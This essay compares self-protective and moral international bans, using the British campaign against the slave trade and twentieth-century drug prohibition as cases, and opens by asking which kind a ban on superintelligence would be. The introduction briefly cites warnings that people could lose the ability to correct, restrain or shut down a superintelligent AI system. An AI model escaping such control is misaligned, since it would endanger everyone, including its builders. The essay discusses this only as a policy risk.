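# Self-protective and moral prohibitions, and which kind a ban on superintelligence would be

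## What separates a self-protective ban from a moral one?

A prohibition regime is a set of international rules and national criminal laws that bars states, private persons or both from an activity. Such regimes cover piracy, slavery, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the making of biological weapons. Governments promise one another, usually by treaty, to give up the activity and suppress it. Each government then makes it a crime at home.

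A prohibition is self-protective when a state supports it because it expects the activity to harm the state itself or its own people. It is moral when the state supports it because it considers the activity wrong, whether or not the activity harms that state. Both definitions depend on a state's motive at a particular time, not on the text of a treaty, so two governments can sign the same treaty for different reasons. Most real bans rest on a mixture of the two motives. Even ministers in a single cabinet can disagree about why they are signing, so talk of what "a state" wants is a kind of shorthand.

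The newest candidate for a ban is superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that such a system might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They warn that loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, could endanger everyone's survival, including that of citizens of the country that built it. In late 2025, some 68,000 people signed a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a prohibition, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). A draft treaty from the same period, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would commit its parties not to develop or deploy superintelligence by any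 means.

### Why prohibition regimes form

The concept of a prohibition regime comes from the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann. His *Global prohibition regimes* (1990) examines how norms against piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, hijacking and the killing of endangered animals spread from country to country, and finds two main reasons for their spread. One is practical. Police lose their powers at the border, and a counterfeiter can print one country's banknotes in another. A deal with one neighbour doesn't solve this, because the counterfeiter can move to a country without a deal.

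Nadelmann distinguishes the other inducement, a group of moral and emotional factors, from political and economic advantage. These factors include religious belief, humanitarian feeling, fear, prejudice, paternalism, individual conscience, faith that the same rules suit everyone, and a compulsion to convert others. That compulsion leads to moral proselytism, in which people or states that consider an activity wrong try to make others give it up too.

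Nadelmann also describes four or five stages that such prohibitions commonly go through. *Nadelman* (2008), a set of reading notes on the article, quotes his description at length. At first, most societies consider the activity legitimate, at least under certain conditions, and states often take part in it. Lawyers, religious groups and other campaigners then redefine it as an evil, and governments back away from open involvement. Next, the campaigners press every state to criminalize the activity and join international conventions against it. If they succeed, police act against it in much of the world. In some cases, the activity then shrinks to a small scale in obscure places. The norms that go global usually mirror the criminal laws of the states that have dominated world politics.

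A regime needs more than conviction to reach the last of these stages. In Nadelmann's view, success also depends on the resources that states commit and on how easily they can enforce the ban, since a ship, for example, is harder to hide than a packet of drugs. A ban may therefore fail even though everyone believes in it, or succeed with few believers because the offence is easy to detect. Compliance, which means doing what a ban requires, must therefore be distinguished from signing the ban and from the ban achieving its purpose. The essay collection *Regulating Global Security* makes a similar distinction in its scale for prohibition regimes. It calls a regime strong if the forbidden activity becomes much rarer, and weak if most countries have the law on their books but criminal organisations and uncooperative states continue the activity.

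Nadelmann's two inducements differ from the self-protective and moral motives. The weakness of national policing explains why states need each other's help, but not why they want the activity stopped, and a state could seek help against smugglers from either motive. Nadelmann also lists fear with prejudice and religious belief, among the things that have nothing to do with advantage. Some fears belong there, such as a panic about foreigners and their habits. But a government that expects a weapon to kill its own citizens is also afraid, and its fear is a judgement about its interests. Nadelmann does not include weapons among the activities used to introduce the concept, but later scholars applied it to them, as *Regulating Global Security* does for nuclear, chemical and biological arms. The contrast between self-protective and moral bans is thus a tool for comparing cases, and it needs its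 own test.

### Three questions to put to a ban

To tell a self-protective ban from a moral one, we can ask whom the activity harms, whether the harm reaches the state that carries it out or lets its people do so, and whether a purely selfish state that accepted the facts would still want the ban.

The phrase "accepted the facts" means the facts as the ban's supporters describe them. Without it, the last question would not distinguish a government that doesn't care about a danger from one that doesn't believe in it. Scholars of security use the term macrosecuritisation for the political process by which a danger comes to be accepted as a threat to humanity's survival that justifies exceptional measures. A state that has not accepted the danger in this way may refuse a self-protective ban without being less selfish or more wicked than the states that sign.

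"Selfish" needs a limit too. If it covers wanting a good reputation or a quiet conscience, every state that ever gave anything up did so selfishly, and the question can't separate one kind of ban from the other. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, a 1999 study of why states follow rules, Hurd similarly complains that unless scholars limit the idea of self-interest, it covers every other motive and no evidence could count against it. So the test should count only the harms that the activity itself does. The scorn of other governments doesn't count, because it results from breaking the ban and so can't be a reason for having one.

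The clearest moral ban is one where the victims are foreigners and the harm never reaches the state imposing the ban, so self-interest gives that state no reason to act. The Atlantic slave trade seems to fit, although Britain's campaign against it was less simple. Self-protective bans are more varied, because a state can need protection from different kinds of people.

A state may support a ban because it needs protection from outsiders. Pirates rob the ships of every trading nation, and a government with merchants at sea wants them gone for entirely selfish reasons. The same government may have no objection to raiders who attack only its rivals. Bans on other people's harmful acts are generally weak in this way, because each state has a reason to want the others bound but much less reason to be bound itself.

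A state may also try to protect its citizens from themselves, for example by forbidding a drug. A selfish government could well want to keep its workers and soldiers sober, which would justify a law at home, border guards and pressure on the countries that supply the drug. It would not justify caring what people in a distant country consume among themselves. When a government insists that foreigners also forbid the drug to their own users, either it expects the foreign trade to spill over or it is engaged in moral proselytism. Even at home, the distinction is harder to draw because the ban is paternalistic, and Nadelmann counts paternalism among the moral factors. One way to clarify it is to ask whether the government would still forbid the drug if it turned out to be harmless. If so, the government objects to the intoxication rather than the damage.

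The remaining kind of danger also strikes the state that creates it. A germ can escape from the army laboratory that bred it. A gas that destroys the ozone layer exposes its manufacturers, along with everyone else, to more ultraviolet light. If the warnings are right, losing control of a superintelligent system would also harm the state that built it. In all these cases, a selfish state has some reason to hold back even if no one is monitoring it.

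The strength of a state's self-protective reason for restraint depends on how much of the harm its own conduct causes. One country's gases cause a small part of the total damage, while its factories keep all of the profit, so it is tempted to free ride, which means enjoying the safety that others' restraint provides without restraining itself. When a single act could cause the whole disaster, a state that understands the danger has no wish to go ahead if the others hold back. But if it expects someone else to go ahead anyway, its own restraint may achieve nothing, and it may prefer to be first. This is a trust game, in which each side prefers joint restraint to every other outcome but will not restrain itself if it expects the other to go ahead. The difference matters for treaty design because others' restraint gives a free rider an opportunity to cheat, but removes the reason for cheating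 in a trust game. A treaty for a trust game therefore needs to give each side good reason to believe that the others will hold back.

### Two routes to compliance

A state's reasons for wanting a ban can differ from its reasons for later obeying it. March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, distinguish two logics of action that can explain obedience. Under a logic of consequences, people choose by estimating what each option will bring them, knowing that others do the same. Under a logic of appropriateness, they ask what kind of person or state they are, what kind of situation they are in, and what the rules require of such a person or state in that situation.

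The logic of consequences reduces to a sum. Suppose a state would gain *g* from the forbidden activity, would suffer a penalty *s* with probability *p*, and would do itself harm *h* by the act. A calculating state breaks the ban when

*g* > *ps* + *h*.

If a ban protects only foreigners, the harm a state does to itself by breaking it, *h*, is zero, and only the penalty and the chance of detection, *p*, can deter it. According to Hurd, obedience sustained by coercion alone requires enormous spending on surveillance and enforcement, and few comply when the enforcer isn't watching. If breaking the ban would also endanger the state that breaks it, *h* may be large enough to make inspectors unnecessary, provided that the state believes in the danger. Either way, a state obeys only as long as the expected harm and punishment outweigh the gain from breaking the ban, *g*. A new enemy raises *g*,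 and a better method of concealment lowers *p*. A safety measure that seems to work lowers *h* and removes part of the reason for the ban.

The logic of appropriateness leads to different expectations. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) gives the best-known account of how it takes hold. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describe a life cycle in which campaigners first persuade a few governments. These campaigners act largely from empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. One example is Henry Dunant, the Geneva banker who saw the battlefield of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. Once enough states have adopted the norm, rarely fewer than a third, the rest follow quickly. It took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, for twenty states to adopt women's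 suffrage, and some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years.

Governments that adopt the norm late need not share the founders' convictions. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that they conform because they want legitimacy and esteem and want to fit in with other states. They want to be respected members of international society, partly because their own citizens judge them by that standing. The norm becomes internalised, or "taken-for-granted", only at the end of the cycle, when conforming is almost automatic. A prohibition that has reached this point is a taboo, which governments hardly consider breaking, whatever the advantage.

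If a ban has become a taboo, states can be expected to obey it even where they would gain by breaking it and nobody could catch them, and to go on obeying after the original reasons have lapsed. A moral ban has this advantage only if it becomes a taboo, and Finnemore and Sikkink stress that many norms never do. While its advocates are still trying to persuade states, a ban has few adherents to rely on. Scholars also disagree about which norms will spread. One proposal in Finnemore and Sikkink's survey is that norms against bodily harm to the innocent have the widest appeal, which would explain why the campaign against slavery succeeded and the temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, did not. Richard Price, a historian of the taboo on chemical weapons, objects that those weapons are no more terrible than others that states still permit.

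A state may obey a moral ban out of calculation, as when a government that sees nothing wrong in an activity gives it up because a stronger power threatens it. Self-interested compliance can also turn into habit. March and Olsen suggest that states often enter an arrangement for what they can get out of it, then acquire habits and identities through long experience of following its rules, and pass these on to officials who never made the original calculation. On that view, a ban adopted out of fear could become a taboo, but only if states went years without finding enough reason to abandon it before the habit formed. March and Olsen also report the view that states tend to act on whichever is clearer, the consequences or the rule. If so, a state that sees a plain and valuable gain will probably calculate, while one that can't tell what an activity would bring has more reason to fall back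 on a rule.

### How to tell which motive is at work

Governments' explanations are poor evidence of why they act. A selfish government has good reason to talk about humanity, since moral language wins allies and requires no sacrifice, while a government moved by conscience has reason to talk about interests when it addresses parliaments and foreign ministries that don't share its scruples. Explanations can therefore mislead in either direction, and discounting the moral language won't correct for that.

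Public justifications show that a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of American land mines in South Korea. The United States went to some trouble to explain why it had to keep them, which it would have had no reason to do if it had not recognised an emerging norm against mines. We can't tell from the explanation whether American officials thought mines were wrong or merely found them embarrassing. A fully internalised norm is harder to detect, because people see no need to defend conduct that no one questions.

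Observers are also biased towards explanations based on self-interest. March and Olsen point out that it is easy to explain a decision as calculated advantage after the event, because the framework can fit almost anything and because politicians themselves find such explanations natural. A historian who looks for an interest behind a humanitarian treaty will usually find one. The historian still has to show that the interest moved the people who decided, and Hurd concedes that this can't be proved conclusively because nobody can see inside a decision-maker's head.

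Some evidence is nonetheless much better than speeches, including the costs a state bears. A government that gives up a profitable trade and pays for ships to suppress it gives stronger evidence of moral conviction than one that renounces something it never wanted. The cost it expected matters more than the actual cost, which it may have misjudged. Cabinet minutes, military assessments and letters between ministers help here because they record what officials said when they had no public to impress. These records can also mislead, since officials who act from moral conviction may present their reasons as prudence to hard-headed colleagues.

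The most telling evidence is how a state behaves when its interests change. If it drops a ban as soon as the forbidden activity becomes useful, the ban probably rested on self-interest. A state that relaxes its ban after new research shows the activity to be harmless had been protecting itself, whereas one that keeps the ban just as strict had some other objection. A state that keeps a ban against its interests may be acting from conviction or from habit, and the archives sometimes show which. Officials with a conviction discuss the temptation and reject it, but the files contain no such discussion if the ban has become a taboo.

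## Was the ban on the slave trade purely moral?

In 1807 the British Parliament forbade British subjects to trade in slaves, closed the West Indian colonies to new captives and barred foreign slavers from British ports. This seems the strongest candidate for a moral ban, because the victims were Africans, the trade did Britain no obvious harm, and a selfish government would have had good reasons to continue it. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape (1999), reports that British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805. British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar, and both shares were rising.

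### What Britain gave up

Kaufmann and Pape define a costly moral action as one that a state justifies on moral grounds and that leaves its citizens, on balance, worse off in wealth, lives or security. Most citizens should know that the policy involves losses. Its strongest supporters must also bear some of them, because a group that put all the losses on others would simply have hijacked the state. They find only one case that clearly qualifies, Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade from 1807 to 1867.

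Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. The navy, the diplomats and the courts account for only 0.05 percent. The rest is mostly lost business, together with higher sugar prices and the £20 million that Parliament paid slaveholders when it freed Britain's own slaves in 1833. The items in their table add up to 1.95 percent rather than the printed total of 1.78. The gap equals the entry for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with another entry for goods sold to slave traders. The estimate also depends on what Britain would have earned if it had continued the slave trade, which nobody can observe. But even half the estimate would be nearly four times the share of national income that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

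Kaufmann and Pape also count about 5,000 British deaths, mostly from disease. A webinar published by History Reclaimed, a website run by British historians, gives a figure of more than 2,000, but that covers only the warships' casualties. Kaufmann and Pape also include army garrisons, inland expeditions and officials in Sierra Leone.

In 1807 abolitionists thought other countries would soon follow Britain, and they usually played down the cost of each new step. That year's vote therefore shows less willingness to pay than the sixty-year total suggests. Some supporters did expect to lose money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the trade although they thought abolition would lose them exports to Africa. Later decisions are better evidence because the costs were clear by then. Parliament agreed to the £20 million when the public was demanding lower taxes, and Britain sent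 more ships when other countries failed to cooperate.

### Did Britain profit from abolition?

The best-known case for a selfish motive comes from Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago. His *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) argued that slavery had helped finance British industry, but that by the time of abolition the sugar islands were in decline and industrial capitalism no longer needed them. On this view, Parliament gave up something that was no longer profitable. Walvin's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* describes a general consensus that Britain acted for economic reasons and traces it to Williams, whereas Kaufmann and Pape call the claim of decline discredited.

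The trade figures are hard to reconcile with a decline before abolition. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803 to 1807. The decline came after abolition, when sugar production in the British islands fell by nearly a quarter over thirty-five years while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. According to another article on History Reclaimed, the number of Africans transported and the price paid for them were both still rising when Britain banned the trade, so it was giving up large potential profits.

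Williams's claim about industrial finance has more support. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2022) compares parts of Britain with more and less slaveholding wealth and concludes that this wealth sped up industrial growth. Williams could therefore be right about how slavery enriched Britain even if he was wrong about why Britain gave up the trade. If slavery was still contributing to growth, abolition was a larger sacrifice.

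Kaufmann and Pape also consider whether Britain gained power. Some abolitionists promised that trade with Africa in other goods would grow, but it didn't. The navy acquired bases in West Africa, but they were thousands of miles from the important sea routes and had almost no other use until the 1880s. Britain might have wanted to deny slaves to its rivals in the sugar trade, but by the late 1830s that would mainly have raised sugar prices for British shoppers. The West Indian planters would have benefited, but they had no political influence by then.

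Some defenders of the empire thought abolition would weaken it. Petley (2015) quotes a letter in which Admiral Nelson promised a Jamaican sugar planter that he would defend the West Indian colonies against the "damnable and cursed doctrine" of William Wilberforce, the abolitionists' leader in Parliament. Nelson was writing to a friend and may have wanted to please him, but the letter shows that an officer concerned with Britain's security could see abolition as a threat to it.

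### Conscience at home and fear of God

Kaufmann and Pape's more surprising finding is about the abolitionists' own motives. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons already considered slavery immoral because it violated a universal right to liberty, but for decades they did almost nothing about it. The movement that finally acted drew its core support from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 percent of the adult population in 1807.

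The law excluded Dissenters from universities and military commissions and made them pay tithes to the Anglican Church, which they had left. The Church owned two slave plantations in Barbados, and colonial governments persecuted Dissenting missionaries for preaching to slaves. Many Dissenters therefore saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Anglican hierarchy as parts of one corrupt system, and they fought slavery as part of a struggle to reform England. They recognised Africans as God's children but knew little about African cultures and had little respect for them. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that concern for all humanity is seldom strong enough to make people accept heavy sacrifices for foreigners, and that people are more likely to do so when the cause is part of a programme of reform at home.

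This finding does not make the ban any less moral, since the Dissenters certainly considered the trade wrong. Their fear of God is harder to classify as moral or self-protective. Kaufmann and Pape say the abolitionists' strongest concern was fear for the country's fate. Most Dissenters believed that God punished whole nations for their sins, and many Britons saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as such a punishment. That may help explain why the movement became prominent in the 1780s. In 1807, during the war with France, the leading abolitionist James Stephen told readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the source of God's anger.

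Anyone who believed that God ruins slave-trading nations had a selfish reason to want the ban. A government that held this belief would see the trade as a danger to itself and its people, like an escaped germ, so in that sense the motive was self-protective. But a germ infects people whether or not anyone has done wrong, whereas the abolitionists expected punishment only because they already believed that the trade was a sin, so their fear could not have replaced their moral judgement.

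Fear of divine punishment could still have turned belief into action. A Briton who disliked slavery but thought it none of his business had a new reason to care if he believed God would punish Britain for it. However, much of the evidence comes from sermons, pamphlets and speeches in which abolitionists were trying to persuade others. A preacher might stress divine punishment because it moved his listeners, even if his own reasons for opposing slavery were different. Some abolitionists also condemned slavery without relying on the threat. John Wesley, the leader of the Methodists, wrote in 1774 that slavery was inconsistent with natural justice, and that the West Indian islands should lie uncultivated for ever if they could not be farmed without slaves.

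Fear of divine punishment also explains Britain's own withdrawal better than its later campaign against foreigners. A nation that feared God's judgement on its sins could end its own trade without stopping Brazil's. Some abolitionists, however, argued that other nations' sins endangered Britain too. In 1851 Russell Lant Carpenter, a Unitarian, argued that Britain must try to reform America or America would corrupt Britain, which made self-protection a reason for moral proselytism.

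Wilberforce could count on about thirty members of the Commons who opposed slavery out of religious conviction, too few to pass a bill, and the rest had other reasons for their votes. Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting alliance a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade support for each other's measures. The abolitionists had nothing to trade, because they agreed on little except slavery, but supporting their popular cause made ministers look responsive. Conservatives also found abolition easier to concede than wider voting rights, since most of its effects would fall overseas. These motives were self-interested, but the politicians were worried about discontented Britons, so they weren't protecting themselves against the slave trade.

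### Fear of enemies and of slave revolt

The clearest appeal to national security came in 1806, when Parliament began by banning the slave trade to colonies that Britain had recently captured from France. Supporters presented the ban as wartime common sense, because Britain would probably have to return those colonies when peace came and would then have supplied the enemy with workers. Kaufmann and Pape call this a pretence that fooled nobody. When a critic in the House of Lords accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of disguising abolition as national interest, Grenville replied that if this were true he would be glad "not of the disguise, but of the abolition".

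The argument had some force even if the people who made it had another purpose. A selfish government at war has reason not to strengthen its enemy's plantations. But by the same reasoning, Britain should have kept supplying its own colonies. The Act of 1807 cut those off as well, which self-protection could not justify.

Slave revolt was a more direct danger. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose against their masters, and in 1804 the victors founded Haiti. Planters who fled to American ports brought slaves with them, and southern legislatures feared these slaves would spread the revolt. Georgia banned slave imports from the West Indies in 1793. Two years later North Carolina forbade settlers from the islands to bring in slaves over fifteen. South Carolina had suspended the African trade in 1787, largely because its planters were in debt, and it extended the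 suspension after the revolt began.

None of these states gave up slavery, and South Carolina's behaviour shows that conscience had little to do with its ban. In 1803, when a cotton boom and new land in the west had made the ban expensive, the state let the African trade resume. Traders landed some 40,000 people there before a federal ban took effect in 1808. Yet, as one would expect of a state protecting itself, South Carolina continued to exclude slaves from the West Indies, whom it still considered dangerous.

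In Britain, according to Blackburn's *Gunboat Abolitionism*, the same revolt in Saint-Domingue and the panic over the French Revolution at first stalled abolition, and Wilberforce stopped pressing for it in Parliament. Its prospects improved when renewed war with France made Haiti Britain's ally in practice and victory at Trafalgar in 1805 removed the threat of invasion. Kaufmann and Pape describe the same sequence. Britain abolished the trade when it felt safer, which is hard to explain if fear was the main motive. Blackburn also points to prestige, since British politicians expected the United States to end slave imports in 1808 and did not want the Americans to gain the moral credit.

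Revolt may have mattered more to the later decision to free the slaves. Ablan (2024) finds that members of Parliament were more likely to support abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies where revolts had occurred, and estimates that this accounts for 37 to 43 votes. Revolts destroyed property and reduced the value of slaves, so owners were more willing to give them up for compensation. This explanation doesn't easily fit the 1807 ban on the trade, because Parliament didn't buy out the slaveholders then. Revolts also influenced votes through public opinion. After a rising in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches. Kaufmann and Pape write that this disgusted much of the British public.

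### Why Britain persisted

The navy's attacks on foreign slavers until 1814 are weak evidence of Britain's motives, because Britain was at war with most of the countries concerned and would have seized their ships anyway. An account of those motives has to explain why Britain continued the attacks in peacetime, and especially why it sent more ships after 1835.

Kaufmann and Pape explain Britain's persistence mainly by electoral politics. After the reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters, more than the usual gap between the two main parties, so neither party could safely ignore them. Habit and prestige also helped keep the campaign going. The Foreign Office had set up a Slave Trade Department in 1821, and some leaders came to think that Britain would look weak if it gave up. In 1850 the Commons defeated a motion to withdraw the ships from West Africa.

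The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan used newly assembled archival records to study parliamentary votes on whether to end the Royal Navy's patrols against the slave trade. They found that principled opposition to the trade was the main factor in support for the patrols, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Britain gained no direct economic benefit from the patrols. At their peak, in the late 1840s and early 1850s, they occupied more than 14 percent of the navy's fleet, and ships remained on the African coast even during the Crimean War.

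The members knew that the patrols were expensive, so their votes are strong evidence. The finding also fits the electoral explanation, since a member might have supported the patrols out of moral conviction or because he needed the votes of Dissenters who had that conviction. In either case, the patrols continued because of moral belief, though the minister who sent the ships might not have shared it.

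Britain's commitment to ending the slave trade had limits. In 1846 Parliament ended the duties that had favoured sugar from British colonies, which made slave-grown sugar cheaper for British consumers and raised the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba. By the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the highest level ever reached. Huzzey (2010), in *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain*, interprets the dispute over the duties as a contest between two kinds of antislavery thought rather than a victory of cheap food over conscience. One of them held that slavery was both immoral and less productive than free labour.

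### Governments that did not share the motive

Other governments readily agreed to bans. The United States banned slave imports in 1808, France agreed to end the trade in 1815, Spain and Portugal in 1817, and Brazil in 1826. Yet traders shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850.

These governments resisted enforcement. Britain wanted a mutual right of search, which would let each country's warships stop slavers under the other's flag. It also wanted joint courts to try the crews, and the power to condemn ships fitted out for slaving even if they had no captives on board. A British court ruled in 1817 that Britain had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime without a treaty. A captain could therefore escape by raising the flag of a country that had refused to sign one, often the United States. Governments defended their sovereignty over their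 own ships, and many French and American observers suspected that Britain was using the slave trade as an excuse to control the seas.

Only a penalty could deter a calculating state from breaking such a ban, and slavers who could choose which flag to sail under ran little risk of one. Britain's restraint increased the temptation, because demand for sugar was growing and rival planters could still buy the workers that British planters had to do without. Signing a ban was an easy way to satisfy Britain. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), a study of the campaign in Brazil, reports that the country made the trade a crime in 1831 but that the trade boomed as the decade went on. It cites an estimate that the patrols stopped only about 10 percent of the traffic.

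Britain did more to reduce the slave trade by coercing governments than by intercepting ships. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal accepted a treaty that satisfied Britain. An Act of 1845 extended the practice to Brazilian ships. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil passed a law against the trade that it actually enforced. Marginal Revolution reports that Gwee and Tan draw a similar contrast: the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly, whereas Brazil's law had a large effect.

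Kaufmann and Pape estimate that direct British efforts eliminated about 80 percent of the trade, and they attribute the rest to independent decisions by France and the United States. Their figure counts the bans that Brazil and Cuba enforced under pressure as entirely Britain's achievement. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* objects that this sort of account neglects Brazil's role. British force had failed there for long periods, and it worked in 1850 partly because the Brazilian state had grown more capable and its leaders had changed their calculations. A government that doesn't share the motive for a ban needs another reason to enforce it, and British pressure was only part of Brazil's reason.

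Moral agreement spread slowly, and where it was missing, compliance depended on relative power. *Possibilities and Limits of International Cooperation* (2021) describes a growing consensus from the mid-1840s that slavery was a crime against humanity, and a network of treaties that reached the Americas, Africa and the Arab world. But when French anger over searches grew in the 1840s, Britain suspended its search agreement with France. Britain began seizing slave ships in Cuban waters in 1858 but withdrew for fear that the United States would take the island. The United States accepted mutual search only in 1862, during its civil war over slavery, and Cuba banned further imports in 1867.

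## Was drug prohibition a moral crusade or self-defence?

Opium harmed mainly its users, who by 1900 lived in Europe and America as well as Asia. A government could therefore want a ban to rescue foreigners, to protect its own citizens, or both. The ban developed in three main steps. In 1909 thirteen governments met in Shanghai as the International Opium Commission, which could not make a treaty but called for the gradual suppression of opium smoking. In 1912 twelve of them signed the International Opium Convention at The Hague and agreed to confine opium, morphine and cocaine to "medical and legitimate purposes". The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 replaced the earlier treaties and limited production and trade to medicine and science. Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter explain in *Change is Possible* (2012) that the treaties before 1961 had mostly regulated the drugs rather than prohibited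 them.

### The American campaign

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898. Under Spanish rule, licensed dens had sold opium to Chinese residents. American officials abolished this system, but according to the encyclopedia article *Narcotics Policy*, opium then became easier to get and more Filipinos used it. Charles Brent, the Episcopal Church's missionary bishop in the islands, wanted to stop the trade altogether. In 1906 he urged President Theodore Roosevelt to call an international conference, and he later presided over the meetings in Shanghai and The Hague. His fellow delegate Hamilton Wright, a physician, did much of the diplomatic work and pressed Congress for a national drug law.

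Brent's campaign was moral proselytism, but it required little sacrifice from the United States, which had no opium crop and no colonial opium revenue to protect. Britain, by contrast, had given up a large and profitable business when it abandoned the slave trade. The United States had no national ban when it called the Shanghai meeting. Congress forbade imports of smoking opium in February 1909, while the delegates were in session.

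American officials also wanted to regain goodwill in China after Chinese merchants boycotted American goods in 1905 to protest the treatment of Chinese immigrants. Supporting China's campaign against opium was an easy way to do that. Wright wrote that this support had brought the United States prestige in China and could ease resentment of its commercial policy there. *Narcotics Policy* describes the American motive as "simultaneously moralistic and economic". The economic motive was selfish, but it was not a form of self-protection.

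Some Americans did fear addiction at home, but the timing makes this a weak explanation for prohibition. Paoli and colleagues cite research that puts the peak of American opiate addiction in the 1890s, at 4.6 people per thousand. The rate then fell because doctors had learned how addictive opiates were and prescribed less. Addiction had been declining for at least fifteen years when Congress passed its main drug law, the Harrison Act of 1914. Alarm grew anyway, partly because the typical addict was no longer a patient but a young, poor man. Prejudice added to the alarm. In a 1910 report to Congress, Wright claimed that cocaine led black men in the South to commit rape.

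The moral case against opium came partly from Asia. *How the East Influenced Global Drug Prohibition* (2013) points out that Asian prohibitions came before Western ones, and suggests that missionaries in China may have absorbed the idea from the people they were trying to convert. According to Origins' *The World of Opium*, a review of a book by the historian Steffen Rimner, British campaigners borrowed some of their rhetoric from the Chinese statesman Prince Gong.

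The United States never joined the League of Nations, which administered drug control between the wars, but it kept pressing other governments for stricter treaties. During the Second World War it pressed Britain to close its colonial governments' opium monopolies in Asia, with what *Breaking the monopoly system* calls "a moralistic, self-interested zeal". Britain prohibited opium in most of its Asian colonies in 1943. Japan was occupying them at the time, so the decision cost Britain no immediate revenue.

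American pressure can't fully explain why drug prohibition spread worldwide, because American prohibitionists also tried to spread their ban on alcohol in the 1920s and failed. Levine (2002), in *The Secret of Worldwide Drug Prohibition*, calls that campaign an utter failure. European governments were far more willing to act against narcotics than against drink. Levine adds that governments of every kind found drug laws useful for justifying undercover policing, surveillance and raids, often against people who had nothing to do with drugs.

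### China and fear of addiction at home

China had the best claim to be defending itself. It banned opium imports in 1799, when most of the supply came from British India, and by the 1830s it was losing silver to pay for the drug. After two wars with Britain, it legalised the trade under Western pressure. By 1906 some 16 million Chinese, about 6 percent of adults, may have been dependent on opium, although most users smoked only on festive occasions. *Harms Caused by China's 1906-17 Opium Suppression Intervention* (Windle, 2013) reports that officials had come to see opium as a threat to the nation's health and an obstacle to economic and military progress. They were willing to give up a large source of tax revenue to get rid of it.

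In September 1906, a Chinese imperial decree ordered the gradual suppression of opium. If China had acted alone, Indian opium could have replaced the domestic crop, so in 1908 Britain agreed to cut India's exports to China by a tenth each year while China reduced its own production. British officials toured the provinces with Chinese colleagues to check that production was falling. Britain had become willing to help because India depended less on opium revenue, the British public increasingly saw the drug as a danger to health, and missionaries were lobbying for a ban.

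Chinese opium production fell by 89 percent in five years, from about 35,000 tonnes in 1906 to 4,000 in 1911. Windle shows, mostly from British consular reports, that soldiers enforced the ban by uprooting crops, burning houses and shooting farmers who resisted. Few farmers received help to earn a living another way. China was protecting the nation at the expense of many of its own people. Windle argues that their anger helped to weaken first the empire and then the republic that replaced it in 1912. Inspectors declared the whole country free of opium in 1917, but by then it was breaking up among warlords. Many of them encouraged farmers to plant poppies again to fund their armies.

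Other governments also protected only their own people. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands restricted opiates at home during or after the First World War, but in the mid-1920s the main Asian colonies of the European powers still had more than a million opium smokers, many of whom bought from official monopolies. Japan strictly prohibited opium at home but sold it to registered addicts in Taiwan, where the monopoly at first supplied about a fifth of the colonial government's revenue. Japan gradually tightened the system and reduced the number of smokers. Still, a government would have had difficulty defending different rules for home and colony if it considered the trade wrong, but not if it wanted to keep its own citizens healthy.

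The two motives also led to different laws. In 1926 a British committee concluded that addiction was a disease, and doctors could keep prescribing heroin to patients already addicted, which fits the aim of limiting harm. American authorities prosecuted doctors who did the same, which fits better with the view that taking the drug is itself the offence. Paoli and colleagues find support for the view that the American policy increased crime among users. Britain registered only a few hundred addicts a year until the mid-1960s, but opiate use there had fallen sharply before the law changed, so its milder policy also started with a smaller problem.

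### "Evil" and "danger" in the 1961 Convention

The parties to the 1961 Convention used both moral and self-protective language. In the preamble, printed in Tractatenblad's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1962), they call addiction "a serious evil for the individual" that is also "fraught with social and economic danger to mankind", and they accept a duty to "prevent and combat this evil".

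Calling addiction an evil gave governments a reason to overrule adults who harm only themselves, while calling it a danger to mankind gave even a selfish government a reason to care about addicts abroad. Danger alone might have justified only warnings and medical supervision. The word "evil" was also less purely moral than it sounds, because it referred to addiction, which is a harm, and the parties called the medical use of narcotics indispensable.

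Levine describes how later campaigners combined the moral and self-protective arguments by calling drugs plagues and invading evils. A plague spreads from person to person, so the image made a private vice look like a public threat. It also made the threat easy to exaggerate. In the 1980s, American politicians and journalists warned that crack cocaine would spread through the middle class, but few people who tried it kept using it heavily for long.

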